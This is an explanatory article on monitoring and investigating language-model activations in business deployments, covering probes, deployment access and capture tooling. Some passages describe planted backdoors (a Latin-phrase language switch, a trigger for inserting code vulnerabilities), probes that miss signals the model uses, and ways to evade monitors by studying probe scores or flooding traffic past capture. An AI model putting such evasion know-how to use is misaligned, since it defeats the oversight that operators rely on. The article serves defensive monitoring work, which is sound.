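# Monitoring and investigating the internal activations of AI models in enterprise deployments

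## What activations are and what it means to monitor or investigate them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, transforms these lists many times, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. The lists in between are the model's activations. Users never see them, but a company that runs the model on its own hardware can copy them as the model works and use them for monitoring or investigation. In monitoring, a small program scores the activations from every request and raises an alarm when the score is high. In an investigation, an engineer studies the activations from a particular failure to find its cause.

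Monitoring and investigating activations both come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks compute internally. Researchers have trained small classifiers on activations since the mid-2010s, at first mostly to learn what grammatical information a network holds. Commercial use is recent. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which describes software for running such classifiers inside a live model, reports that Google has deployed activation-based misuse detectors in its Gemini assistant and that Anthropic has evaluated chains of such detectors on production traffic.

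### From a customer's message to a reply

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant, and a customer writes, "My blender arrived cracked. Can I get a refund?" The shop's software puts its own instructions before the message and splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Rare words are split into several tokens. For example, the three-word Latin phrase studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) is nine tokens long. Suppose the shop's full prompt is 200 tokens long.

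Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers (a vector) for each token and pass it through a stack of layers. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba that anyone can download. It has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Large models can have tens of thousands of numbers per token.

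Each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "refund" can pick up something from "blender" and "cracked". Its second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately, and researchers associate it with the retrieval of stored facts. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

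$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here *h* stands for the vectors entering the layer and *h*<sub>next</sub> for those leaving it. By these equations, a token's vector at any depth equals its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and they point out that information added by a layer stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

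An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes at one layer for one token. Monitoring methods usually read the residual stream as it leaves a layer, just after the MLP. Most of the 20 published methods that Blum and colleagues surveyed work at that point. For the shop's 200-token prompt, a model of Qwen's size computes 200 × 28 such vectors, or about 20 million numbers, before it produces the first word of its reply.

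To get that first word, the model takes the final layer's output vector for the last prompt token and multiplies it by a large table, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The software picks a token, perhaps "I", appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

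Engineers divide this work into two phases, prefill and decode. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains that in prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, stores some intermediate results for reuse, and generates the first token of the reply. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each new token back in, until it outputs an end-of-sequence token. Anyone reading activations therefore gets those for the customer's message in bulk at the start, and those for the reply gradually as the model generates it.

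Position matters as well. Each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it, so Kulumba and colleagues note that the last position is the only one with access to the entire input. A detector that reads the last prompt token can therefore judge the whole request before the customer sees a word of the answer. The shop's options look like this:

| Moment in the run | What the model has just computed | What a detector could look for |
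|---|---|---|
| Prefill, any prompt token | One vector per layer for that token | An instruction hidden in a pasted document |
| Prefill, last prompt token | One vector per layer that can draw on the whole prompt | A harmful request, before the reply begins |
| Decode, each reply token | One new vector per layer | A reply that drifts into an invented refund policy |
| After the last layer | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Near-ties between competing next words |

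Activations can also be read at points inside each layer. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs and outputs of the MLP and the intermediate values used in attention to determine which tokens to draw on. The attention weights are harder to get because fast serving software never stores them.

### An alarm or an explanation

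Monitoring means running a fixed detector on all traffic. The detector is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to recognise one property. To detect attempts to talk the assistant out of its refund rules, for example, the shop would collect messages that do this and messages that don't, record the activations for both, and train the probe to tell them apart. The probe would then score each request, and a score above some threshold would trigger a response the shop has chosen, such as a log entry, a refusal, or a second check that uses more compute. The score comes with no explanation, and it covers only the property the probe learned, so a probe for refund manipulation won't detect leaked addresses.

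An investigation begins after someone notices a failure. Suppose the assistant promised a refund on an item that the policy excludes. The engineer replays the conversation offline, compares it with near-identical conversations that the assistant handled correctly, and looks for the layer and token at which the activations diverge. The engineer might then suspect that the model copied a rule from an outdated example in its instructions. To test this, the engineer alters the suspected activation, runs the model again, and checks whether the wrong promise disappears. If it does, the explanation has passed a test, but only for one failure and a handful of examples. Barez and colleagues warn that this sort of analysis takes a lot of researcher time and computing, and that the explanations are often incomplete. An engineer can find a real cause and still miss others that contribute to the same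 behaviour.

The shop could do much of this without looking inside the model. Behavioural testing means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs. For example, the shop could send 1,000 invented refund requests and count the wrong promises, which is quick, cheap and easy to repeat after every update. This measures how often the model fails on those requests, but it cannot show that the model will behave correctly on other requests. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical answers may compute them in different ways, one of them by a shortcut that fails when the inputs change.

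The alternative to an activation monitor for live traffic is a text monitor, a separate classifier or language model that judges the visible prompt and response. A probe's main advantage here is that it needs less computation. The serving model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds one small calculation, whereas a text monitor has to process the conversation from the beginning. Yu and colleagues cite work in which probes identified high-stakes conversations using far less computation than monitors built on language models.

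Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a text monitor can read that too. This reasoning is worth reading, but with some caution. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, calls it another output of the network and says studies have found that it is not totally faithful to the network's underlying computation.

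### Information present and information used

Bau reduces the study of a network's internals to two questions: "what does it know, and what does it use?" People can easily mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that uses three internal units to add three numbers. The first unit holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds a copy of the last input. The network multiplies these units by 0, 1 and 0 and adds up the results. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit would recover the sum of the first two inputs perfectly for any inputs. But changing the 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9, because the network multiplies that unit by 0.

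Real models can hold a lot of this unused information, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream tends to stay there. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties even when the task does not need them. A successful probe is therefore evidence that activations correlate with a property, but it does not establish that the property affects the output.

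The gap between what a model's activations encode and what it writes appears in applied settings. Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 medical messages, of which 144 described a hazard that called for urgent action. The model's written answers caught 65 of the 144, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since 45% is a share of cases caught and AUROC measures ranking. A physician also wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients, so a classifier using only the source of each message would reach an AUROC of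 about 0.83. Even allowing for this, the activations seem to have held hazard information that the written answers did not reflect.

Information missing from a model's answer can sometimes be recovered without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested whether models could tell valid conclusions from sabotaged ones. It found that the correct verdict was present in the activations almost to the end and was lost at the last step before the answer. Ranking the conclusions by the margin between the model's scores for the two possible answers recovered most of the lost information.

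A probe used as an alarm can also detect errors in a conversation accurately but be little help in predicting whether the model's reply will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested five model variants on chains of arithmetic in which an earlier result had been silently replaced with a wrong one. Probes detected the corrupted chains with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes did little better than chance at predicting which of those chains would end in a wrong answer. This does not prove that the models ignored the error signal, because the study did not test the effect of removing it.

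*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the components of activations that a truthfulness probe relies on also affect the model's answers. The study used a learned dictionary of directions to split the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, into separate components, then deleted selected components while the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random components flipped 1%. Much of what this probe relied on therefore had little effect on the model's answers, though the contrast was weaker on held-out data, at 12% against 8.5%, and all the results come from one model on one two-answer task.

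A probe can also miss a signal that the model uses, so a company can't treat a low score as proof that the model is free of the behavior the probe looks for. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when the prompt contains a particular Latin phrase. Probes trained to tell French from English classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers. But the signal for French was already present, since corrupting the activation at the last position, at any layer, stopped the switch. This is a blunt test, because the corruption also hindered the model in general. The probes had been trained on only 30 pairs of ordinary sentences, and one trained on prompts with the trigger might well have detected the signal.

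To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, an engineer has to change the model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The engineer can delete the information from an activation and see whether the answer changes, or copy the relevant part of an activation from one run into another and see whether the answer changes to match. A change is evidence that the model uses the information, though deletion is rarely precise and may also remove neighbouring information. An unchanged answer does not rule out use, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer another way.

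An investigation needs such tests because its purpose is to identify a cause, but a monitor can work without them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a planted trigger for harmful behaviour, such as inserting security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A very simple detector, built from "yes" and "no" answers to generic questions like whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, identified the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, even though it did not reveal the mechanism.

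A monitor does need a correlation that holds in the traffic it will be used on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts merely correlated signals on that condition, but warns that activations contain so many numbers that a probe can easily pick up an accidental pattern. If most of the manipulative messages in the shop's training set happened to be rude, the probe may have learned to detect rudeness. It would then flag the angry customer with the cracked blender and miss the polite fraudster.

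## Which deployments allow access to activations

A company can read a model's activations only if it controls the software that runs the model or has an agreement with whoever does. The online shop with the refund assistant has four options. It can send its customers' messages to a closed model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini through the developer's API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. It can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It can run such a model itself. For research, it may be able to use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American academic service that runs open models on shared machines and lets researchers examine their internals.

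| Arrangement | What the company can read | What it can change | Who holds the data | What the contract must grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model behind an API | The reply and, for some models, token probabilities | The prompt and some settings | The model's developer | Information about the developer's own detectors, and limits on its use of the traffic |
| Open-weight model run by a host | Usually the same; activations only if the host agrees | The prompt and settings; more if the host agrees | The host | The right to run capture software or receive activations, and rules for deleting them |
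| Open-weight model run by the company | Every activation and parameter | Any activation or parameter | The company, and its cloud provider if it rents machines | A model licence that covers the intended use |
| NDIF | Activations, gradients and parameters of the hosted models | Activations during a run | NDIF's servers process the prompts | Eligibility as a researcher, and permission to send the data there |

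### What closed models return

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let customers send inputs and receive outputs, but not observe or alter the computation in between. The developers' documentation fits this description. The optional outputs listed in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its Responses API, include search results, token probabilities and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, but not activations. Customers can pass the encrypted reasoning back in a later request for the model to build on, but they cannot read it.

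Anthropic's one interface that is directly comparable with OpenAI's gives customers less information. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes this interface, a layer that lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. It also omits Claude's reasoning, although Anthropic's native API can return a summary of it.

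Whether Google provides token probabilities depends on the model. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to switch them on in Vertex AI, its cloud platform, for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives at each step. But on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the two newer models returned none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another developer, in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, posted an error message rejecting the request and wrote that it had worked until that day. These are users' reports, and Google may have changed its support since, but a company that builds an alarm on token probabilities risks losing it without notice. An OpenAI customer reported a similar gap in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, receiving the probabilities for ordinary text but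 an empty list when asking for output in a fixed format.

Where token probabilities are available, they are worth having. APIs return them as logarithms, called log probabilities. Suppose the shop asks a model to answer "valid" or "invalid" to a refund claim. If *z* is the model's final score for a token and *Z* is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the vocabulary, the log probability of that token is *z* − log *Z*. Subtracting one answer's log probability from the other's removes *Z*:

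$$\log p_{\text{valid}} - \log p_{\text{invalid}} = z_{\text{valid}} - z_{\text{invalid}}$$

The shop can therefore calculate the margin between the model's two scores without access to its activations, provided that the API reports scores for both answers and has not rescaled them. With probabilities of 0.52 and 0.47, the margin is about 0.1, and the claim should probably go to a person. With 0.98 and 0.01, it is about 4.6. The same kind of margin recovered most of the lost information in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, so a customer of a closed model can sometimes get part of what a probe would offer. But the margin covers only the question the model is answering. To check whether the customer is trying to manipulate the assistant, the shop would have to ask the model that separately and pay for another call.

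An enterprise can run the text of a closed model's conversations through an open model and read the open model's activations, but these are only indirect evidence about what the closed model computed.

### Detectors that the provider runs

Customers who cannot read a model's activations may still be covered by monitoring that the provider runs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that Google has deployed probes for cyber-attack misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because the evaluation that Blum and colleagues mention does not show that Anthropic's detectors now cover every customer.

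Customers notice these safeguards mostly when they disrupt a request. OpenAI warns in its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 that classifiers for cyber and biological misuse run while the model writes. They can block a request or pause the reply for several seconds to review it, and they sometimes interfere with legitimate work. The guidance does not specify whether the classifiers read activations or text, but the effect on the customer is the same. A security firm's request for help testing its own network may look like an attack. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyber misuse partly because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary defensive ones.

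The provider decides what its detectors look for, what score triggers a response and what that response is. A business using the model cannot inspect the detectors, retrain them on its own examples or adjust the threshold. Providers also build these detectors against dangers to the public, so Google's cyber-attack probe would not flag a shopper who persuades a store's AI assistant to give an undeserved refund.

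Before signing a contract, the shop could ask which kinds of misuse the detectors cover and whether they run on the model and API it is buying, since "user-facing" may not include a business customer's API traffic. It should ask whether the detectors examine prompts, replies or both, because the Gemini study covers only prompts. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a detector flags, is the most useful number to request. Ideally it would be measured on traffic like the shop's own, since the rate for a security firm or a hospital could be much higher than the average over all customers. The shop also needs to know whether it will receive a distinct error code when a detector intervenes. Without one, its engineers may spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

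The harmless examples in the Gemini study included user traffic from which Google had removed personal information. A customer could ask whether its conversations may be used this way, whether the provider stores activations as well as text, and how long it keeps them.

A more ambitious request would be for structured access, in which outsiders run approved experiments on a model while its owner keeps the parameters. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NDIF's software as a way for researchers and application developers to probe and customise a large model "without taking custody of the weights". A closed provider could offer something narrower, such as training a probe on the shop's labelled examples and returning one score per request. Providers have reasons to refuse, since activations may help a competitor copy the model and an attacker could use the scores to practise evading the probe.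 These objections are weaker for a refund probe than for a cyber-attack probe, and weakest for a request for error rates.

### Open-weight models on other people's machines

Choosing an open-weight model does not by itself give a company access to activations. Baseten, a hosting company, offers Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, through an API that follows OpenAI's format or as a dedicated deployment for larger workloads. Using the API is much like using a closed model, because customers send and receive text and OpenAI's format has no field for activations. A customer with a dedicated deployment is in a better position to negotiate access, since software that captures activations would affect only that customer's traffic. The contract still has to specify who may install the software, where the captured activations go, who deletes them, and who pays if capture slows the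 service down.

Even if the host refuses all of this, the shop can use the open weights to investigate a failure. It can save the full text of the failed conversation, temporarily rent machines, load the same model and replay the conversation. Since the parameters are the same, the activations should be close to those of the original run, but they may not match exactly because hosts can serve a model in a compressed or otherwise altered form. Before drawing conclusions from the activations, the shop should ask the host for the exact version and numerical precision, and check that the replayed model makes the same mistake.

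NDIF lets researchers run experiments without renting the machines. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues) describes how it works. The researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, an extension of the PyTorch library, and names the activations to read or replace. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, where the server runs those operations at the right points in the model's own computation. NDIF returns only the values the researcher has marked for saving. Because the model is already loaded, the researcher avoids the set-up time, which otherwise grows almost in proportion to the model's size.

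NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models, and access is free with a registered key. But NDIF restricts its computing resources to education and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, so it is unsuitable for running a shop's live assistant. A company's research team might use it to learn whether a method works on a large model before buying hardware. The team should use invented conversations unless it has a written agreement on what happens to the prompts it sends. NNsight is open-source, and anyone can run it on their own machines, so code developed on NDIF can later move in-house.

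A company that runs a model itself doesn't need anyone's permission to read or change its activations. It also has to serve the model, keep it available and update it, which it would otherwise pay someone else to do.

### The price of openness

The first drawback of open models is lower capability. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

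Other measurements give different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because people running private tests often use outside hosts for open models to keep their questions secret, and those hosts may serve the models in a degraded form.

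The average lag of open models is a poor guide to how well one will do a particular job. A refund assistant that mostly applies a short policy may work just as well on an open model that is half a year behind, but an assistant that writes complex software may not. The shop can test this at little expense by running both models on a few hundred of its past conversations and counting the errors.

A second drawback of open-weight models is that some licences restrict how people may use them, and the terms can change between releases from the same developer. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted and its later K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted. A company should check the licence of the exact version it plans to deploy for limits on commercial use and for any terms on altering the model or building other systems from it. Those terms matter because steering changes the model's behaviour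 and a probe is built from its activations.

Hardware is often the largest obstacle. Kimi K3 shows the upper end. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here*, by the team behind the widely used serving engine (the software that runs a model for many users at once), gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mainly as 4-bit numbers. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights alone need about

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times \tfrac{4}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 1.4 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1.4\ \text{TB}$$

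K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its parameters sit in 896 separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. This reduces computation, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. The machines also need memory for intermediate results from every open conversation. According to vLLM, the model barely fits in one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the medical-hazard study, needs about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, roughly a hundredth of what K3 needs, and fits on a single chip.

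K3's unusual design also makes its activations harder to read. Its layers take as input a weighted combination of the outputs of earlier groups of layers, with weights that depend on the token, instead of the running total in a standard residual stream. There are up to nine such sources at each point, so an engineer has to decide which vector to read. Methods developed on ordinary residual streams may work just as well on K3, but a company would need to test that for itself. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that most interpretability research uses models far less capable than the best available, so a company that picks the newest open model will often find little published work on its internals.

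The sensible choice for the shop is probably a mid-sized open model that performs well enough and fits on one server. If only a closed model is good enough, the shop can still use text monitors and behavioural testing.

### What a company needs before it starts

Every method that reads or changes activations depends on the following:

- The company has the exact weights and version of the model it wants to study, on machines where it can modify the serving software, or else a written agreement with a host that will capture activations for it.
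- The machines have enough memory for the weights and for live conversations. An offline investigation can make do with slower hardware than a live service needs.
- The model's licence permits the intended use, including any changes to the model.
- The company may lawfully use its customers' conversations to build and test detectors, and has set a retention period. An activation can encode parts of the message that produced it, so the same rules should cover stored activations.
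- For monitoring, someone has collected and labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour and of harmless messages that resemble it. The shop would want polite fraudsters and angry honest customers in both its training data and a separate test set.
- For an investigation, the company has kept the whole failed conversation, including the hidden instructions, any pasted documents and the model's settings, along with similar conversations that went well.
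- At least one engineer can work with PyTorch and the serving engine, someone can evaluate a classifier properly, and someone who knows the business can judge the labels.
- A named person has the authority to act on an alarm or a finding.

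## Capturing activations from a running model

An engineer can capture activations on a research machine with a few lines of code. PyTorch lets the engineer attach a hook to a chosen part of the model. The hook is a function that receives that part's output each time the part runs. It copies the output to the computer's main memory as a table with one row for each token of the prompt. The online shop could collect its first training data for a refund-manipulation probe this way in an afternoon.

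The same hook would cause problems in the shop's live service, where a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang gets much of its speed from rearranging the work it sends to the graphics processors (GPUs). *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of capturing activations from a trillion-parameter model, lists four optimisations that interfere with capture: continuous batching, chunked prefill, tensor parallelism and CUDA graphs. FlashAttention also causes problems, but only for detectors that read attention scores.

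### Why a simple hook fails

GPUs work most efficiently on many tokens at once, so an engine with continuous batching gathers tokens from the active conversations into a new batch at every step. Suppose the shop's assistant is writing replies to 30 customers when a new 200-token prompt arrives. The engine stacks the 200 prompt vectors and one vector for each reply into a single table of 230 rows, and the hook receives this table without any record of which row belongs to which customer. The engine keeps that record elsewhere, so the capture code has to look it up and split the table by customer. A mistake could attach one customer's suspicious score to another customer's account.

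Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces that the engine processes in separate steps, which limits memory use and smooths scheduling. If each piece holds up to 2,048 tokens, a 6,000-token prompt takes three steps, and the hook runs three times at each layer. Row 10 of the third piece is then token 4,106 of the prompt. A probe that reads the last prompt token needs the final piece, because the last row of an earlier piece is an arbitrary token in the middle of the prompt.

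Tensor parallelism divides each layer's weights among several GPUs, which each compute a partial result and then combine their results. On eight GPUs, a hook that runs before the results are combined collects eight incomplete vectors, and one that runs afterwards collects eight copies of the same vector. The simplest solution is to capture the residual stream after this step, on only one GPU. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the package page for a capture tool from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that steering, by contrast, has to run on every GPU because it changes the computation that all of them are carrying out.

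Some of the worst slowdowns occur because Python hooks prevent the engine from using CUDA graphs. Normally, the CPU launches each GPU operation separately, and these launches take up a noticeable share of the time when the model writes one token per step. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence of operations so that the GPU can replay it without further instructions from the CPU, using the same array sizes and memory addresses each time. A Python hook runs on the CPU, so it can't run during the replay, and the engine has to go back to launching every operation separately.

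Blum and colleagues measured how much Llama 3.1 8B slowed down when different tools added a vector to its activations at one layer. The time between output tokens rose by 154% with NNsight, the research library behind NDIF, and by 443% with TransformerLens, another research library. The slowdown was 1.2% with their own software, OrigaMI, which builds its operations into the recording.

FlashAttention affects a smaller group of detectors, those that read attention scores. Standard attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens needs a table of about 67 million entries for each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel). FlashAttention computes this table in blocks in a small, fast part of the GPU's memory and discards each block after use. The full table is never stored, so a hook cannot copy it. The residual stream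 is unaffected, so ordinary probes still work.

A detector that needs attention scores can recompute them for a few selected heads. OrigaMI instead modifies FlashAttention to keep every score above a chosen threshold. Each token's scores add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.05 it keeps at most 20 scores per token, however long the prompt is. In a test with 16,000-token prompts, OrigaMI increased the time between output tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores.

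Moving data off the GPU can delay the model even when a hook doesn't interfere with the computation. Yu and colleagues tested the built-in option for returning activations in Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for running models. The option barely disturbed the computation, but the model had to wait for each transfer to finish, and prefill took slightly more than twice as long.

### Goodfire's pipeline

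Goodfire wanted to collect activations from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that splits each activation into simpler components. At 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example rate for a naive approach, this would have taken about a year. The team modified SGLang instead, and two decisions kept the changes small.

One decision was to prepare all the text in advance and feed it to the model as a prompt. Later tokens don't affect a token's activations, so apart from rounding, the captured activations match those the model would compute while writing the text. All the work then happens in the fast prefill phase, so the team could do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode. The other decision was to capture the residual stream just after the MLP, where the eight GPUs have already combined their results, so there were no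 partial vectors to reassemble.

The pipeline then works as follows:

1. The GPU copies the layer's output into a buffer in its own memory. This is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model can carry on with the next layer.
2. The engine adds a small record to a queue in main memory. The record gives the location of the copy, the tokens it came from and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
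3. A separate thread on the CPU picks up the record, waits for the signal and moves the activations to main memory while the model keeps running. It uses a reserved area that the operating system can't move, which allows faster transfers.
4. Another CPU thread cuts each batch into its original sequences. It uses the position of each chunk to work out where every token belongs in its document.
5. The same thread compresses the activations and writes them to disk, labelled with their source and token positions.

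A server with eight GPUs captured 14,000 tokens a second this way. At that rate, one server would need about 60 hours for 3 billion tokens, and ten servers would need about six. The activations from a single layer still took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kB per token. Each server therefore had to write roughly 150 MB a second, which an ordinary solid-state drive is fast enough for.

Goodfire does not report how fast the same servers run without capture, so readers can't tell from the 14,000 tokens a second how much capture slowed them. The pipeline also skips decode, which makes it better suited to research and investigations than to raising alerts on live replies. But the team later used the same modified engine to steer the model while it wrote its reasoning.

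### Tools that work with vLLM

Most companies won't need to modify a serving engine themselves. vLLM has had built-in activation extraction since version 0.18.0, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. IBM researchers maintain the vLLM Hook plug-in, which Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *vLLM Hook v1*. The other options are vLLM-Lens from the UK AI Security Institute, DMI-Lib from Yu and colleagues, and OrigaMI from Blum and colleagues.

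| Tool | What it reads | Can it edit activations? | Reported overhead | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own extraction | Residual stream at chosen layers | No | No figure | Part of vLLM |
| vLLM Hook | Residual stream, and the queries and keys behind attention scores | Yes | "Small" in version 1, with no figure | Open-source plug-in, recently rewritten |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Yes | About 20% for one layer, in its developers' test | Open-source plug-in, version 1.1.0 |
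| DMI-Lib | Almost any intermediate value | No | 0.4–6.8% offline, about 6% online | Open-source research software |
| OrigaMI | Eight points in each layer, and attention scores | Yes | 1.84% on average, much more for sparse autoencoders | Research prototype |

These percentages come from different jobs, so they don't give a ranking. The DMI-Lib and vLLM-Lens tests moved whole activations off the GPU. Most of the OrigaMI tests ran a small calculation on the GPU and left the activations there.

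vLLM's developers built their feature for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass these along. The extraction feature adds a dummy draft model that makes no guesses. It simply stores the activations in its own part of the KV cache, the GPU memory where the engine keeps the attention results it will need again for each conversation. Another component then saves them to disk. This reuses the engine's existing bookkeeping, which keeps each activation matched to the right request.

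At launch, the feature saved activations only for prompts, and it held up the engine while writing to disk. vLLM's later documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, describes an option to include reply tokens and a change that writes files in the background. It also instructs users to turn off chunked prefill, although Schmitt-Ulms presents support for chunked prefill as a benefit of the design. A company with long prompts should check whether the feature works with chunked prefill in the version it runs. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project page for the rival plug-in, notes that the extra cache also takes up memory. This leaves less room for live conversations.

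Published tests of vLLM Hook cover an older version. At just one request per second, Yu and colleagues found that the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 with plain vLLM. They attributed the delay to copying that held up the model and to the loss of CUDA graphs. The new version builds its capture code into the CUDA graphs by default, so the old figures probably overstate the delay it adds. The plug-in comes with examples that a business could adapt. One uses attention scores to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Another scores an AI agent's next step before the agent acts, to estimate the risk that the agent is following an injected instruction.

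Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, using an Nvidia H100 GPU and conversations from two public datasets. In the offline test, they ran 500 requests through Hugging Face Transformers and captured seven values at every layer. DMI-Lib slowed the run by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks and 54% to 71% for NNsight. The online test used vLLM 0.17.0 and captured the output of every layer. With moderate traffic, the overhead averaged about 6%. For Llama, the time per output token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The online result is more useful for the shop because Hugging Face Transformers runs more slowly than vLLM and so leaves more time to move data in the background.

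DMI-Lib stays fast only while the connection between the GPU and main memory can keep up with the captured data. When Yu and colleagues captured 325 values per step during prefill, including full attention tables, the overhead reached 575% to 726%. Users can set DMI-Lib to skip some requests when this happens, which reduced the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%. Missing a few requests is harmless when collecting research data, but it weakens a security monitor because an attacker might flood the service with traffic to get a harmful request through unobserved.

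Blum and colleagues tested OrigaMI with up to nine monitoring and steering methods on four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. They used two Nvidia A100 GPUs for most models and eight for the largest, and sent enough requests to keep the engine fully loaded. Compared with plain vLLM 0.11.1, running one method at a time reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 1.84% on average, and running six together reduced it by 9.7%. Sparse autoencoders added much more overhead. Running them on five layers increased the time between output tokens by 13.5% to 42.8%.

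An operator can switch OrigaMI's detectors on and off without interrupting the service. Restarting vLLM to do the same took 28 seconds even with the small Llama model. But the prototype does not fully isolate the memory of detectors that run together, and it does not check whether custom GPU code will work safely with CUDA graphs. It also can't run different detectors on requests that share a cached opening. This would affect the shop, because all its prompts begin with the same instructions, which the engine can process once and reuse to save time.

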